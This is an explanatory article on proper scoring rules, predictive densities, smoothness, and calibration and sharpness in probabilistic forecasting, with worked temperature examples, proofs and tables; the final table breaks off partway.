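# Proper scoring rules, calibration and the smoothness of predicted probability densities

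## Predictive distributions and what it means for one to be smooth

A probabilistic forecast of a number, which statisticians call a predictive distribution, gives probabilities for all the values the number might take. Central banks publish such forecasts for inflation, weather services for temperature and rain, and epidemiologists for cases and deaths. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule computes a single penalty from the distribution and the outcome, and the average penalty over many occasions ranks competing forecasters. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to meteorology, where Glenn Brier in 1950 proposed a rule for yes-or-no events that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

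One forecast of tomorrow's temperature may have a density curve with a single rounded hump. Another may give nearly the same probability as the first to every range of a degree or more, yet have a curve made of many narrow spikes. Most people would call the first curve smooth and the second rough, but "smooth" covers several different properties, and the common scoring rules differ greatly in how sensitive they are to each.

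### Tomorrow's temperature as a distribution

The Met Office, the United Kingdom's weather service, counts a temperature forecast as accurate if it falls within 2°C of the observation. In the winter of 2025/26, its forecasts of the daily maximum met that standard 96% of the time one day ahead and 74% of the time five days ahead. Suppose the forecast maximum is 8°C both for tomorrow and for five days from now. If errors are equally likely in either direction, the chance of a maximum above 10°C is about 2% tomorrow and about 13% on the later day, a difference that the single number 8 does not show. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) gives a financial example in which single-number forecasts of daily returns, however accurate, cannot supply the probability that a five-day loss exceeds 5%.

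A predictive distribution gives such probabilities. An example for tomorrow is a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 8°C and standard deviation 1°C, which is close to what the 96% figure implies. We can describe this distribution in three equivalent ways.

The cumulative distribution function (CDF), F, gives the probability that the outcome is at or below a given value. Here F(8) = 0.50, F(9) = 0.84 and F(10) = 0.98. Reading the CDF backwards, from a probability to a temperature, gives the quantiles. The 10% quantile is 6.7°C and the 90% quantile is 9.3°C. The density, f, is the slope of the CDF, and areas under it are probabilities, so the area between 8 and 9 is 0.84 − 0.50 = 0.34. The height of the density at 8°C is 0.40 per degree, so an interval a tenth of a degree wide around 8°C has a probability of about 0.04. With a standard deviation of 0.1°C the height would be 4, which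 is possible because the height is not itself a probability and can exceed 1.

### Three scores and one worked example

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, review the three scores that matter most for forecasts of a number. They write them as rewards; with the signs turned, so that smaller is better, the formulas for an outcome y are:

- Log score: −ln f(y)
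- Quadratic score: ∫ f(x)² dx − 2f(y)
- Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS): ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The function 1{x ≥ y} is a step that equals 0 below the outcome y and 1 from y upwards. The CRPS is the squared difference between the predicted CDF and this step, integrated over all x. All three scores are strictly proper for suitable classes of distribution, which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by reporting the distribution they believe.

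Suppose tomorrow's maximum turns out to be 9°C. This is z = 1 standard deviation above the mean, where the density is 0.242, so the log score is −ln 0.242 = 1.42. The quadratic score is 0.282 − 0.484 = −0.20. For any normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the log score is z²/2 + ln σ + ½ ln 2π. The first term penalises an error that is large relative to the stated spread, and the second penalises the spread.

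Gneiting and Raftery also give a closed form for the CRPS of a normal forecast, which as a penalty reads

σ · ( z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ),

where φ and Φ are the density and CDF of the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With σ = 1 and z = 1 this is 0.683 + 0.484 − 0.564 = 0.60. The unit is degrees Celsius, and for a single-number forecast the CRPS reduces to the absolute error, so a bare "8°C" would have scored 1.00. It would have had no log score at all, because a single number has no density.

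The log score depends only on the density at the outcome. The quadratic score also depends on the integral of the squared density. The CRPS formula does not include the density.

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the predicted CDF evaluated at the outcome, here F(9) = 0.84. Over a series of forecasts, the PIT values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are the true distributions and are continuous. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines calibration as statistical consistency between the predictive distributions and the outcomes. There are several kinds of calibration, and the most familiar requires 90% intervals to contain about 90% of the outcomes. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. Tomorrow's forecast, with a standard deviation of 1°C, is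 sharper than a five-day forecast with a standard deviation of 1.8°C.

### The forms in which forecasts arrive

Forecasters usually supply a predictive distribution as a formula, a set of simulated outcomes, a table of bins or a list of quantiles, and much of the density's shape comes from the choice of format.

| Form | What the forecaster supplies | CDF | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Parameters of a named distribution | Usually a smooth curve | Usually a smooth curve |
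| Ensemble | Simulated outcomes | Staircase with a step at each outcome | None: point masses |
| Histogram | A probability for each bin | Straight segments | Flat steps |
| List of quantiles | Values at chosen probability levels | Fixed only at those levels | Flat steps, if straight lines join the quantiles |

Weather forecasters commonly use a formula for the predictive distribution. According to *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026), they typically use a normal distribution for temperature and a truncated normal, log-normal or truncated extreme value distribution for wind speed. A statistical model sets the parameters by minimising a proper score over past forecasts and observations. The predictive distribution is smooth because the formula is smooth, so its smoothness is no evidence that the weather has a smooth distribution.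 Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that if the formula is normal but the true distribution is skewed or heavy-tailed, the prediction intervals lose their calibration.

An ensemble is a set of simulated outcomes, such as fifty runs of a weather model from slightly different starting conditions. Each run has probability 1/50, so the CDF rises in fifty steps. The CRPS can be computed directly from this stepped CDF, but Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* that computing the log score from samples requires estimating the density first. The log score therefore depends on the estimation method as well as the forecast.

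Bins can imply either a stepped density or point masses. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts large pretrained forecasting models by the form of their output and finds both. TabPFN-TS spreads each bin's probability evenly across the bin, so its CDF is piecewise linear and its density is constant within each bin. Chronos-T5 assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, so its CDF is again a staircase. Narrower bins bring a stepped density closer to a smooth curve, but *A Distribution-to-Distribution Neural Probabilistic Forecasting Framework for Dynamical Systems* (2026) warns that they also increase the computation the model needs and can leave too little data in each bin.

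Quantile lists specify the distribution least completely. A model trained on the levels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 gives nine points of the CDF. A user can join them with straight lines or with a curve, and the two choices give different densities from the same forecast. The list gives no points beyond the outermost levels, and Perez-Diaz and colleagues call extrapolation from such a list to the 1st or 99th percentile unreliable.

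### Why the density magnifies small irregularities

Because the density is the slope of the CDF, a kink in the CDF that is barely visible on a plot becomes a jump in the density. Example data from the CDC, the public health agency behind the FluSight influenza forecasts in the United States, show how easily this happens. One list gives 47, 49, 50, 52, 53 and 54 as the quantiles at levels 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. Each step up the list adds 0.05 of probability, so with straight lines between the quantiles the density is 0.05 divided by the gap:

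| Between | Density per unit |
|---|---|
| 47 and 49 | 0.025 |
| 49 and 50 | 0.050 |
| 50 and 52 | 0.025 |
| 52 and 53 | 0.050 |
| 53 and 54 | 0.050 |

The density doubles, halves and doubles again within six units. Rounding alone could produce this pattern. The values 47.2, 48.8, 50.3, 51.6, 52.8 and 54.0 round to the same list, but the density they imply rises from 0.031 to 0.042 without falling. A reader therefore can't tell from the list whether the forecaster believed the density was lower between 50 and 52.

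Two CDFs can be arbitrarily close while their densities stay far apart. For example, we can add a sine-shaped ripple to the CDF of tomorrow's normal forecast between 7°C and 9°C, with an amplitude of 0.004 and a period of an eighth of a degree. The ripple changes the CDF by at most 0.4 percentage points, but its slope reaches 2π × 0.004 / 0.125 = 0.20, so near 8°C the density swings between about 0.60 and 0.20 within a sixteenth of a degree. Halving both the amplitude and the period halves the largest change in the CDF but leaves the density swing just as large, and this can be repeated indefinitely.

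### Three properties that go by the name of smoothness

The weakest form of smoothness is having a density at all. Where the CDF jumps, a single value has positive probability and the CDF has no finite slope. An ensemble taken literally puts all its probability on its members' values, so no part of it has a density. Sometimes a jump is correct for part of a distribution. For rainfall, the chance of a dry day gives zero a positive probability, which Gneiting and Raftery cite as a reason to define scores through the CDF.

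Requiring a continuous density is stronger than requiring only that a density exist. A histogram has a density, but it jumps at the edges of the bins. Here too, a jump may be an intended part of the forecast. For example, a truncated normal distribution for wind speed has a density that jumps from zero to a positive value at a wind speed of zero. Some methods need even stronger conditions. The Hyvärinen score, another strictly proper penalty, uses the first and second derivatives of the log density, and Waghmare and Ziegel define it only for twice continuously differentiable densities.

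When people look at a plot, they usually take "smooth" to mean free of rapid wiggles, which continuity does not guarantee. Kernel smoothing replaces each point mass with a small bump, whose width is the bandwidth. If each of fifty ensemble members gets a normal bump with a bandwidth of 0.01°C, the density has derivatives of every order, but it is a row of spikes, each about 0.8 high, with almost nothing between them. A bandwidth of 0.5°C would merge most of the spikes into broad humps, although the two curves are equally smooth in the calculus sense. Conversely, a histogram with three bars, the middle one tallest, has jumps but rises and falls only once.

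Roughness in this last sense (rapid rises and falls, jumps or spikes) is a matter of degree, so it needs numerical measures, and it depends on the scale that matters to the user. Two broad peaks do not make a density rough. When a cold front may or may not arrive before noon, a forecaster's honest density for the day's maximum temperature may well have two peaks.

Conformal methods use a model's errors on held-out data to build a predictive CDF with a calibration guarantee that holds on average. This CDF is a staircase, so it has no density. *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions* (Tudor, Kurowicka and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of getting one, because a density shows peaks, skew and tails directly and the log score requires it. It tests them on simulated house prices, for which the true distribution is known, and averages the results over 200 test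 cases. The table gives the results with 1,000 held-out cases. Density error is the squared difference between the predicted and true densities, integrated over all values.

| How the density was made | Density error | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase, kernel smoothing with a tightly limited bandwidth | 3.44 | 1.70 |
| Staircase, direct differences | 0.47 | −1.26 |
| 100 quantiles, direct differences | 0.18 | −1.52 |

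The kernel-smoothed staircase has a continuous density and by far the largest error. The method limited smoothing to keep the CDF within a set tolerance of the staircase, which probably made the bandwidth too narrow to merge the point masses. The CRPS stayed between 0.1074 and 0.1085 in every configuration in the study, including those with larger held-out sets, and Tudor and colleagues call it uninformative for comparing the methods.

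The CRPS and the quadratic score are both proper, so a forecaster who knows the true distribution cannot lower the expected penalty under either score by smoothing it. The CRPS barely changed as the density went from good to very bad, while the quadratic score changed a great deal. This leaves the question of what smoothness could add if a proper score already ranks forecasts.

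## Why a proper score rewards an honest distribution

Under a proper score, no forecast does better on average than the true distribution, but proper scores differ widely in how heavily they penalize different kinds of error.

Suppose a forecaster believes that tomorrow's maximum has the distribution G, with density g, but may report any distribution F, with density f. Let S(F, y) be the penalty when the outcome is y, and S(F, G) the average penalty when outcomes follow G. The score is proper if

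S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G)

for all F and G in the class of distributions it covers. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G. The score gap, S(F, G) − S(G, G), is the expected cost of reporting F instead of G. The same inequality applies whether G is the forecaster's belief or the distribution that generates the outcomes.

### Proofs for the log score and the CRPS

For the log score, the gap is the average of −ln f(y) minus the average of −ln g(y), both taken under G:

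gap = ∫ g(y) ln( g(y) / f(y) ) dy

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It cannot be negative, because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Putting t = f/g gives

−gap = ∫ g ln(f/g) dy ≤ ∫ g (f/g − 1) dy = ∫ f dy − ∫ g dy ≤ 0,

where the integrals run over the values at which g is positive. The gap is zero only if f and g agree (except perhaps on a set of values with probability zero). The last step works because the area under f cannot exceed 1: a forecaster can raise the density in one place only by lowering it in another.

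Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, derives the gap for the CRPS by integrating by parts, but we can also get it one threshold at a time. Fix a temperature x. The outcome is at or below x with probability G(x), and then the penalty at x is (1 − F(x))². Otherwise it is F(x)². The expected penalty at x is therefore

G(1 − F)² + (1 − G)F² = (F − G)² + G(1 − G).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when F(x) = G(x). Integrating over all x gives a gap of ∫ (F − G)² dx. The table also includes the quadratic score, whose gap comes from expanding a square in the same way.

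| Score | Expected penalty of an honest report | Its value when G is N(0,1) | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −∫ g ln g | 1.42 | ∫ g ln(g/f) |
| Quadratic | −∫ g² | −0.28 | ∫ (f − g)² |
| CRPS | ∫ G(1 − G) | 0.56 | ∫ (F − G)² |

N(0,1) is the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It is tomorrow's forecast if we measure temperature as a deviation from 8°C. The first two gaps compare densities and the third compares CDFs, so a ripple that changes the density a lot but the CDF very little barely worsens the CRPS.

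### Where proper scores come from

Brier proposed one scoring rule in 1950, and I. J. Good proposed another, the log score, in 1952. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956 and described all proper scores for a finite number of outcomes. Savage developed the theory in 1971 as a foundation for subjective probability, and Gneiting and Raftery extended McCarthy's description to general outcomes, including forecasts of a number.

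The idea is easiest to see for a yes-or-no event such as rain. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a penalty of

p · S(q, yes) + (1 − p) · S(q, no).

For a fixed report q, the expected penalty is a straight line in p. Let H(p) be the expected penalty of an honest report. The line for q meets the curve H at p = q, and because the score is proper, it never passes below the curve. Each line is therefore tangent to H. A curve that never rises above its tangents is concave, so H bends downwards like an arch.

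The construction also works in reverse, so any concave curve gives a proper score. The heights of the curve's tangent at q, measured at p = 1 and p = 0, are the penalties for "yes" and "no" when the report is q. For H(p) = p(1 − p), these heights are (1 − q)² and q², which is Brier's rule. A report of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. The score gap is the vertical distance from the tangent to the curve at p, here (p − q)².

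For distributions, the same result reads

S(F, y) = H(F) + h(y) − ∫ h(x) f(x) dx,

where H is concave and h is its slope at F. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from technical conditions on infinite values, a score is proper exactly when it has this form, and strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave. They work with rewards, so their curves are convex. There are infinitely many such curves, and so infinitely many proper scores.

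If H has straight stretches, the score is proper but not strictly proper. For example, one such rule gives a penalty of 1 when the outcome reported as more probable does not happen, and 0 otherwise. Reports of 0.6 and 0.9 then receive the same penalty.

The tangent condition matters as much as concavity. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, point out that the absolute error |q − y|, where y is 1 for rain and 0 for none, is improper even though its curve of honest penalties, 2p(1 − p), is also concave. A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.32 from reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 from reporting 1.

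### What an improper score does

The linear score, which is the density a forecaster gave to the outcome, can reward a dishonest report more than an honest one. A forecaster who believes the outcome follows N(0,1), with density g, and reports g honestly has an expected score of ∫ g² = 1/(2√π) = 0.282. Reporting a very narrow spike at zero instead raises the expected score to nearly g(0) = 0.399, because almost all the reported density sits where g is highest. Even a much wider report, a flat density between −1.5 and 1.5, has an expected score of 0.289, which is higher than the honest report's.

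A variant scores a forecast by the probability it places within a fixed distance of the outcome. If the distance is 1 and the forecaster believes the outcome follows N(0,1), reporting that distribution scores 0.52 on average, while reporting a spike at zero scores almost 0.68. So this variant also encourages false confidence.

Brehmer and Gneiting describe a general way to repair improper scores. Their method finds the report that would be best under the improper score for someone who holds the stated belief, and scores that report instead. The forecaster no longer has a reason to distort, because the repaired rule applies the best distortion automatically. For the absolute error on rain forecasts, the repaired rule gives a penalty of 1 when the more probable outcome does not happen. The repair fails for the linear score and its variant because a narrower spike always scores better, so no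 report is best.

Small changes to a proper formula can be just as damaging. If we replace the squared gap in the CRPS with the absolute gap, the expected penalty at each threshold becomes linear in F(x), so the best value is always 0 or 1. The best report is then a single number, the median. For a belief of N(0,1), the expected penalty is 1.13 for the honest report and 0.80 for reporting only the median. Other improper scores reward vagueness. For example, if we divide the squared error by the stated variance, a forecaster can cut the penalty to a quarter by doubling the stated standard deviation.

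### Why proper scores disagree about imperfect forecasts

Real forecasters rarely know the true distribution, so most comparisons are between two forecasts that are both wrong. Suppose the truth is N(0,1), and two forecasts have the right mean but the wrong standard deviation, with σ = ½ for one and σ = 2 for the other. Each forecast's expected log score exceeds that of the true distribution by ln σ + 1/(2σ²) − ½, and its expected CRPS does so by (√(2 + 2σ²) − 1 − σ)/√π. The table also includes the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, which is the negative of the density at the outcome divided by the square root of ∫ f².

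| Stated standard deviation | Log | Quadratic | Spherical | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.133 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.066 | 0.056 | 0.092 |

The forecast that is too wide does better under the log and quadratic scores, the one that is too narrow does better under the CRPS, and the two tie under the spherical score. Du (2020) plots the same comparison for a range of spreads in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, always pairing σ with 1/σ, and finds the same pattern. More data would not resolve the disagreement, because these scores are already long-run averages.

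If the outcome is 0, the narrow forecast is better by 1.39 in log score and by 0.35 in CRPS. If the outcome is 2, which is four of the narrow forecast's standard deviations from its mean, the narrow forecast is worse by 6.1 in log score but only by 0.51 in CRPS. For a normal forecast, the log penalty grows with the square of the distance from the mean, while the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the distance. A few outlying days therefore hurt the narrow forecaster far more under the log score.

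Proper scores differ in how much weight they give to probabilities near 0 and 1. Gneiting and Raftery explain that, for yes-or-no events, a proper score amounts to a weighted average of the losses of users who each act only if the probability exceeds their own threshold. Brier's rule weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives a threshold q the weight 1/(q(1 − q)), which is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. The CRPS integrates Brier's rule over all temperatures, so it also weights all probability thresholds equally.

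Machete compares the scores using pairs of forecasts whose errors are equal in size and opposite in sign. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7, and two forecasters say 0.9 and 0.5. Under Brier's rule, both expected scores differ from that of a 0.7 forecast by 0.04. The log score favours 0.5, with a gap of 0.08 against 0.15, and the spherical score favours 0.9, with 0.03 against 0.05. Machete also proves that, for densities under some symmetry conditions, the log score favours the more uncertain forecast, the spherical score favours the less uncertain one, and the quadratic score and the CRPS rate the two equally.

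The quadratic score and the CRPS treat equal and opposite errors alike, but halving and doubling the spread do not produce equal and opposite errors. At zero, halving the spread raises the density by 0.40, while doubling it lowers the density by only 0.20. Both scores can therefore separate the two forecasts in the table.

Machete suggests choosing the score according to which error does more harm. The spherical score is better when exaggerating the chance of extreme inflation could cause panic buying, and the log score is better when underestimating the chance of a drought could leave a region short of water. This advice is reasonable but limited, because the direction of the preference depends on the kind of error, as the halved and doubled forecasts show for the CRPS.

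### Should only the density at the outcome count?

The log score is local, meaning it depends on the forecast only through the density at the outcome. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that a scientist's conclusions should be judged this way, by the probability they give to a small interval around the true value. He also proved that, under regularity conditions, the log score is the only proper score with this property, up to rescaling and adding a term that does not depend on the forecast.

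Waghmare and Ziegel give a short proof from the characterisation theorem, but a direct argument also works. Suppose the penalty is s(f(y)), where f is the forecast density, y is the outcome and s is a smooth function. If a forecaster who believes the density is g starts from g and moves a little probability from around a to around b, the expected penalty changes in proportion to g(b)s′(g(b)) − g(a)s′(g(a)). If honesty is optimal, this must be zero for every a and b. So u·s′(u) is the same for every density value u, which makes s a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant.

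Du defends locality by showing that non-local scores can rank forecasts badly on a single outcome. For a given forecast, the CRPS is lowest when the outcome falls at the forecast's median, even if the density there is zero. Suppose a cold front may or may not arrive. Forecast A spreads half its probability evenly over 4–5°C and half over 11–12°C. Forecast B has the same shape but is shifted 3.5°C warmer, to 7.5–8.5°C and 14.5–15.5°C. The outcome is 8°C, where A's density is zero and B's is 0.5. The CRPS still ranks A higher, with a score of 1.67 against 1.79 for B (lower is better). The log score is infinite for A and 0.69 for B.

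Du also argues that a difference in log score is easy to interpret and stays the same under a change of variable. A difference of 0.69, which is ln 2, means that one forecast gave the outcome twice the density that the other did. If we convert wind speed to wind power by cubing it, both densities at the outcome change by the same factor, which cancels in the difference. By contrast, in Du's example with two-peaked forecasts of wind speed, the CRPS ranking of the forecasts reverses when speed is converted to power, if the outcome is a speed between 11.5 and 11.9.

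The opposing case comes largely from atmospheric scientists. Gneiting and Raftery object that the log score gives no credit for high probabilities at values close to the outcome, and they consider such credit especially desirable when forecasts have several peaks. Suppose the outcome is 9°C, one forecaster spread all the probability evenly over 7.5–8.5°C, and another spread it evenly over 14.5–15.5°C. Both have an infinite log score, but the CRPS is 0.83 for the first and 5.83 for the second. This difference is sensible if larger errors do more harm.

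Du replies that forecasters should not give zero probability to something that can happen. That avoids infinite penalties, but the log score still puts heavy emphasis on rare events. Giving the outcome a density of 0.0001 instead of 0.001 adds 2.3 to the penalty, nearly three times the average increase from halving the spread. Du also disputes that the CRPS credits probability near the outcome, since B put half its probability within half a degree of 8°C and still lost. That result makes sense only in terms of distance over the whole forecast. All of A's probability lay within 4°C of the outcome, while half of B's was about 7°C away.

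So whether a score should be local depends on what the forecast is for. Du accepts that a non-local score can suit a practical problem such as stock control, but argues that anyone who knows the costs should score forecasts by those costs directly. Often the costs are known only roughly, and then a score that grows with distance is a plausible substitute. Du recommends that evaluations always include the log score, which still allows them to report the CRPS as well. Locality has a drawback when densities are jagged, because the log score for one day then depends on whether the outcome happened to land on a spike or in a trough.

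### What the guarantee assumes

A proper score favors the honest forecast on average, but a dishonest forecast can still score better much of the time. If outcomes follow N(0,1), a normal forecast with the correct mean but half the true standard deviation gets a better log score than the true distribution whenever the outcome is within 0.68 of zero, which happens 50.3% of the time. The narrow forecast is still worse by 0.81 on average, because its losses are much larger than its gains.

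The guarantee also depends on the class of distributions. The proof for the log score assumes that the outcome has a density. If a thermometer records only whole degrees, a forecaster can put narrow spikes on the whole numbers and lower the log penalty without limit. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a 2005 prediction challenge. The problem disappears if the score uses the CDF, or if forecasters give probabilities for the recordable values instead of densities.

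A third assumption is that forecasters value the score linearly, so that a gain twice the size is worth twice as much. Suppose a forecaster is paid 1 − (q − y)² for a report q and believes that the probability of rain is 0.8. If the forecaster values money linearly, the best report is 0.8. If the value instead grows with the square root of the payment, as it might for a risk-averse person, the best report is about 0.74, which narrows the difference between the two possible payments. Machete cites a 2007 study by Bickel, which found that among the quadratic, spherical and log scores, the log score led to the smallest departures from honesty under a non-linear utility of this kind.

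Incentives change more sharply when only the best score wins a prize. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) consider two forecasters, one who believes an event has probability 0.8 and another who believes it has probability 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which the first believes has probability 0.2. If the first instead reports anything above 0.9, that forecaster wins if the event happens, which the first believes has probability 0.8. The scoring rule is still proper, but the forecaster now maximises the chance of coming first rather than the expected score.

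Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly best for every forecaster. A contest has finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some changes to a report don't affect the result. They propose a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning rises in proportion to how far the forecaster's score exceeds the average of the others. With two forecasters and the payment rule above, a forecaster's chance can be ½ plus half of what remains after subtracting the other's score from their own. The forecaster who believes 0.8 then expects to win with probability 0.505 by reporting 0.8 and 0.494 by reporting 0.95. The less accurate forecaster will sometimes win, but in a version with many independent events, the probability of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events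 grows.

Adding events or competitors to an ordinary contest does not reliably make forecasters report honestly. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that forecasters still have reason to misreport in larger contests, though under some conditions their reports stay close to their beliefs. *WOMAC* (2025) gives symmetry conditions under which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

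## Calibration and sharpness

Two forecasters can have the same mean score for different reasons. One may know a lot about tomorrow's weather but state too narrow a range, while the other knows little and states a suitably wide one. Statisticians tell such cases apart by checking calibration and sharpness separately, usually starting with the probability integral transform (PIT).

### Why the PIT of a correct forecast is uniform

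Suppose the outcome Y really has the continuous CDF F that the forecaster reported, and let Z = F(Y) be the PIT. Choose any p between 0 and 1, and let q be the largest value at which F(q) = p. Because F never decreases, Z is at or below p exactly when Y is at or below q. Therefore

P(Z ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ q) = F(q) = p,

so Z is uniform between 0 and 1. For the forecast with mean 8°C and standard deviation 1°C, the PIT is below 0.84 exactly when the temperature is below 9°C, and the chance of that is 0.84.

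If each day's PIT is uniform given that day's forecast, the PIT values from all days together are uniform too, even if the forecast changes from day to day. The converse is false, and this causes most of the difficulties with calibration.

### Reading a PIT histogram

Analysts usually sort the PIT values into 10 or 20 bins and plot the share in each. With ten bins, each contains about 10% of the values if the forecasts are correct. The table shows the effects of three simple errors in normal forecasts when the true standard deviation is 1.

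| Forecast | PIT 0–0.1 | PIT 0.4–0.5 | PIT 0.9–1 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| Standard deviation 0.75 | 17% | 8% | 17% | U |
| Standard deviation 1.25 | 5% | 12% | 5% | Hump |
| Mean too high by 0.5 | 22% | 9% | 4% | Downward slope |

If the forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes land in their tails, and if they are too wide, too many land near the middle. If they are too warm, most outcomes fall in the lower half of their forecast distributions. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and found the same U-shaped histogram for forecasts that were too narrow and the same hump-shaped one for forecasts that were too wide.

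The shape of a PIT histogram does not always identify the error. Suppose every forecast has the right standard deviation, but the mean is 1 too high on half the days and 1 too low on the rest. Each of the two outermost bins holds 20% of the PIT values, so the histogram is U-shaped although no forecast is too narrow. Widening the forecasts would flatten the histogram, but removing the shifts would give much better forecasts.

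Gneiting and Ranjan also summarise the histogram by the variance of the PIT, which is 1/12 for a uniform distribution. They call forecasts underdispersed if the variance is larger than this and overdispersed if it is smaller. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) rejects this definition as ambiguous, because one could just as well convert the PIT values to a normal scale and compare their variance with 1.

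### Forecasts with jumps

If the predicted CDF has a jump, F(Y) is not uniform even for a correct forecast. Suppose the chance of a dry day is 0.6. Then F(0) = 0.6 on every dry day, and the PIT never falls below 0.6. The usual remedy is to draw the PIT at random from within the jump:

Z = F(Y−) + U · (F(Y) − F(Y−)).

Here F(Y−) is the predicted probability of a value strictly below the outcome, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. On a dry day, Z is uniform between 0 and 0.6, and on a wet day it is uniform between 0.6 and 1. Since 60% of days are dry, Z is uniform overall. Where F has no jump, the formula reduces to F(Y).

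The random draw makes the histogram slightly different each time it is computed. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) lists several variants that avoid the draw. One variant spreads each dry day's count evenly over the bins from 0 to 0.6.

For ensembles, weather forecasters plot a rank histogram, which shows how often each possible number of members lies below the outcome. If fifty members and the outcome are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the outcome is equally likely to take any of the 51 possible positions, so the histogram is flat. The outcome then falls outside the ensemble's range with probability 2/51, or about 4%. The staircase CDF gives that event zero probability, so it is slightly overconfident as a forecast even when the members come from the same distribution as the outcome.

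### Four kinds of calibration

A flat PIT histogram is evidence for only one kind of calibration. The table lists four kinds, where F is the day's forecast and Y is the outcome.

| Kind | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | P(Y ≤ y given F) = F(y) for every y | Among days with the same forecast distribution, outcomes follow that distribution |
| Threshold calibration | P(Y ≤ t given F(t)) = F(t) for every t | Among days with a 30% forecast chance of frost, frost occurs on 30% |
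| Marginal calibration | Average of F(y) = P(Y ≤ y) for every y | The average forecast matches the climate |
| Probabilistic calibration | The PIT is uniform | Prediction intervals contain the stated share of outcomes |

Auto-calibration implies threshold, probabilistic and marginal calibration, and threshold calibration implies marginal calibration. Neither probabilistic nor marginal calibration implies the other. The fifty-member ensemble in the last example is marginally calibrated because its members come from the right distribution, but Resin and colleagues show that it is neither probabilistically calibrated nor auto-calibrated.

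A forecaster who misreads the sign of every signal can be marginally calibrated without being threshold calibrated. Suppose each day has a weather state μ drawn from N(0,1), the outcome follows N(μ,1), and the forecaster reports N(−μ,1). Over many days, the average forecast matches the distribution of outcomes, so marginal calibration holds. But the forecaster gives frost a low probability on the days when it is likely, so threshold calibration fails badly. The problem also appears in the PIT histogram, where the lowest and highest tenths each hold 28% of the values instead of 10%.

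Several checks together can still miss an error. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) gives an example with three possible outcomes, which we can call cold, mild and warm. The forecaster issues each of three forecasts on a third of the days.

| Forecast for cold, mild, warm | Frequencies on those days |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
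| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The forecasts are not auto-calibrated, because mild weather occurs 80% of the time when the forecaster gives it a 50% chance. Yet Gneiting and Resin show that both probabilistic and marginal calibration hold, and we can check that threshold calibration holds too. For instance, two different forecasts give cold a 25% chance. Cold occurs 10% of the time under one and 40% under the other, which averages 25%. The errors cancel because each check pools days on which the forecaster made different mistakes.

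To check auto-calibration directly, we would need many days with the same forecast distribution. This is fairly easy for a yes-or-no event, because the forecast is a single probability. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration are equivalent in this case. For temperature or inflation, two forecast distributions are hardly ever identical. Resin and colleagues say that auto-calibration is then very difficult, if not impossible, to check, so analysts rely on weaker kinds of calibration.

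### Four forecasters with flat histograms

Gneiting and colleagues used a simulation to show how little one can conclude from a flat PIT histogram. As in the sign-reversal example, each day has a state μ drawn from N(0,1), and the outcome follows N(μ,1). Four forecasters predict 10,000 outcomes.

- The ideal forecaster knows μ and reports N(μ,1).
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always reports N(0,2), the long-run distribution, which has variance 2.
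- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but reports an equal mixture of N(μ,1) and N(μ+τ,1), where τ is 1 or −1 at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, passes the task to one of three students at random. One student's mean is too high by ½, another's is too low by ½, and the third has the right mean but a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

All four PIT histograms look flat. The 90% intervals contain 89.5% to 90.7% of the outcomes, and the 50% intervals contain 50.1% to 51.3%. The interval widths and scores differ much more.

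| Forecaster | Mean width of 50% interval | Mean width of 90% interval | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.35 | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 1.49 | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
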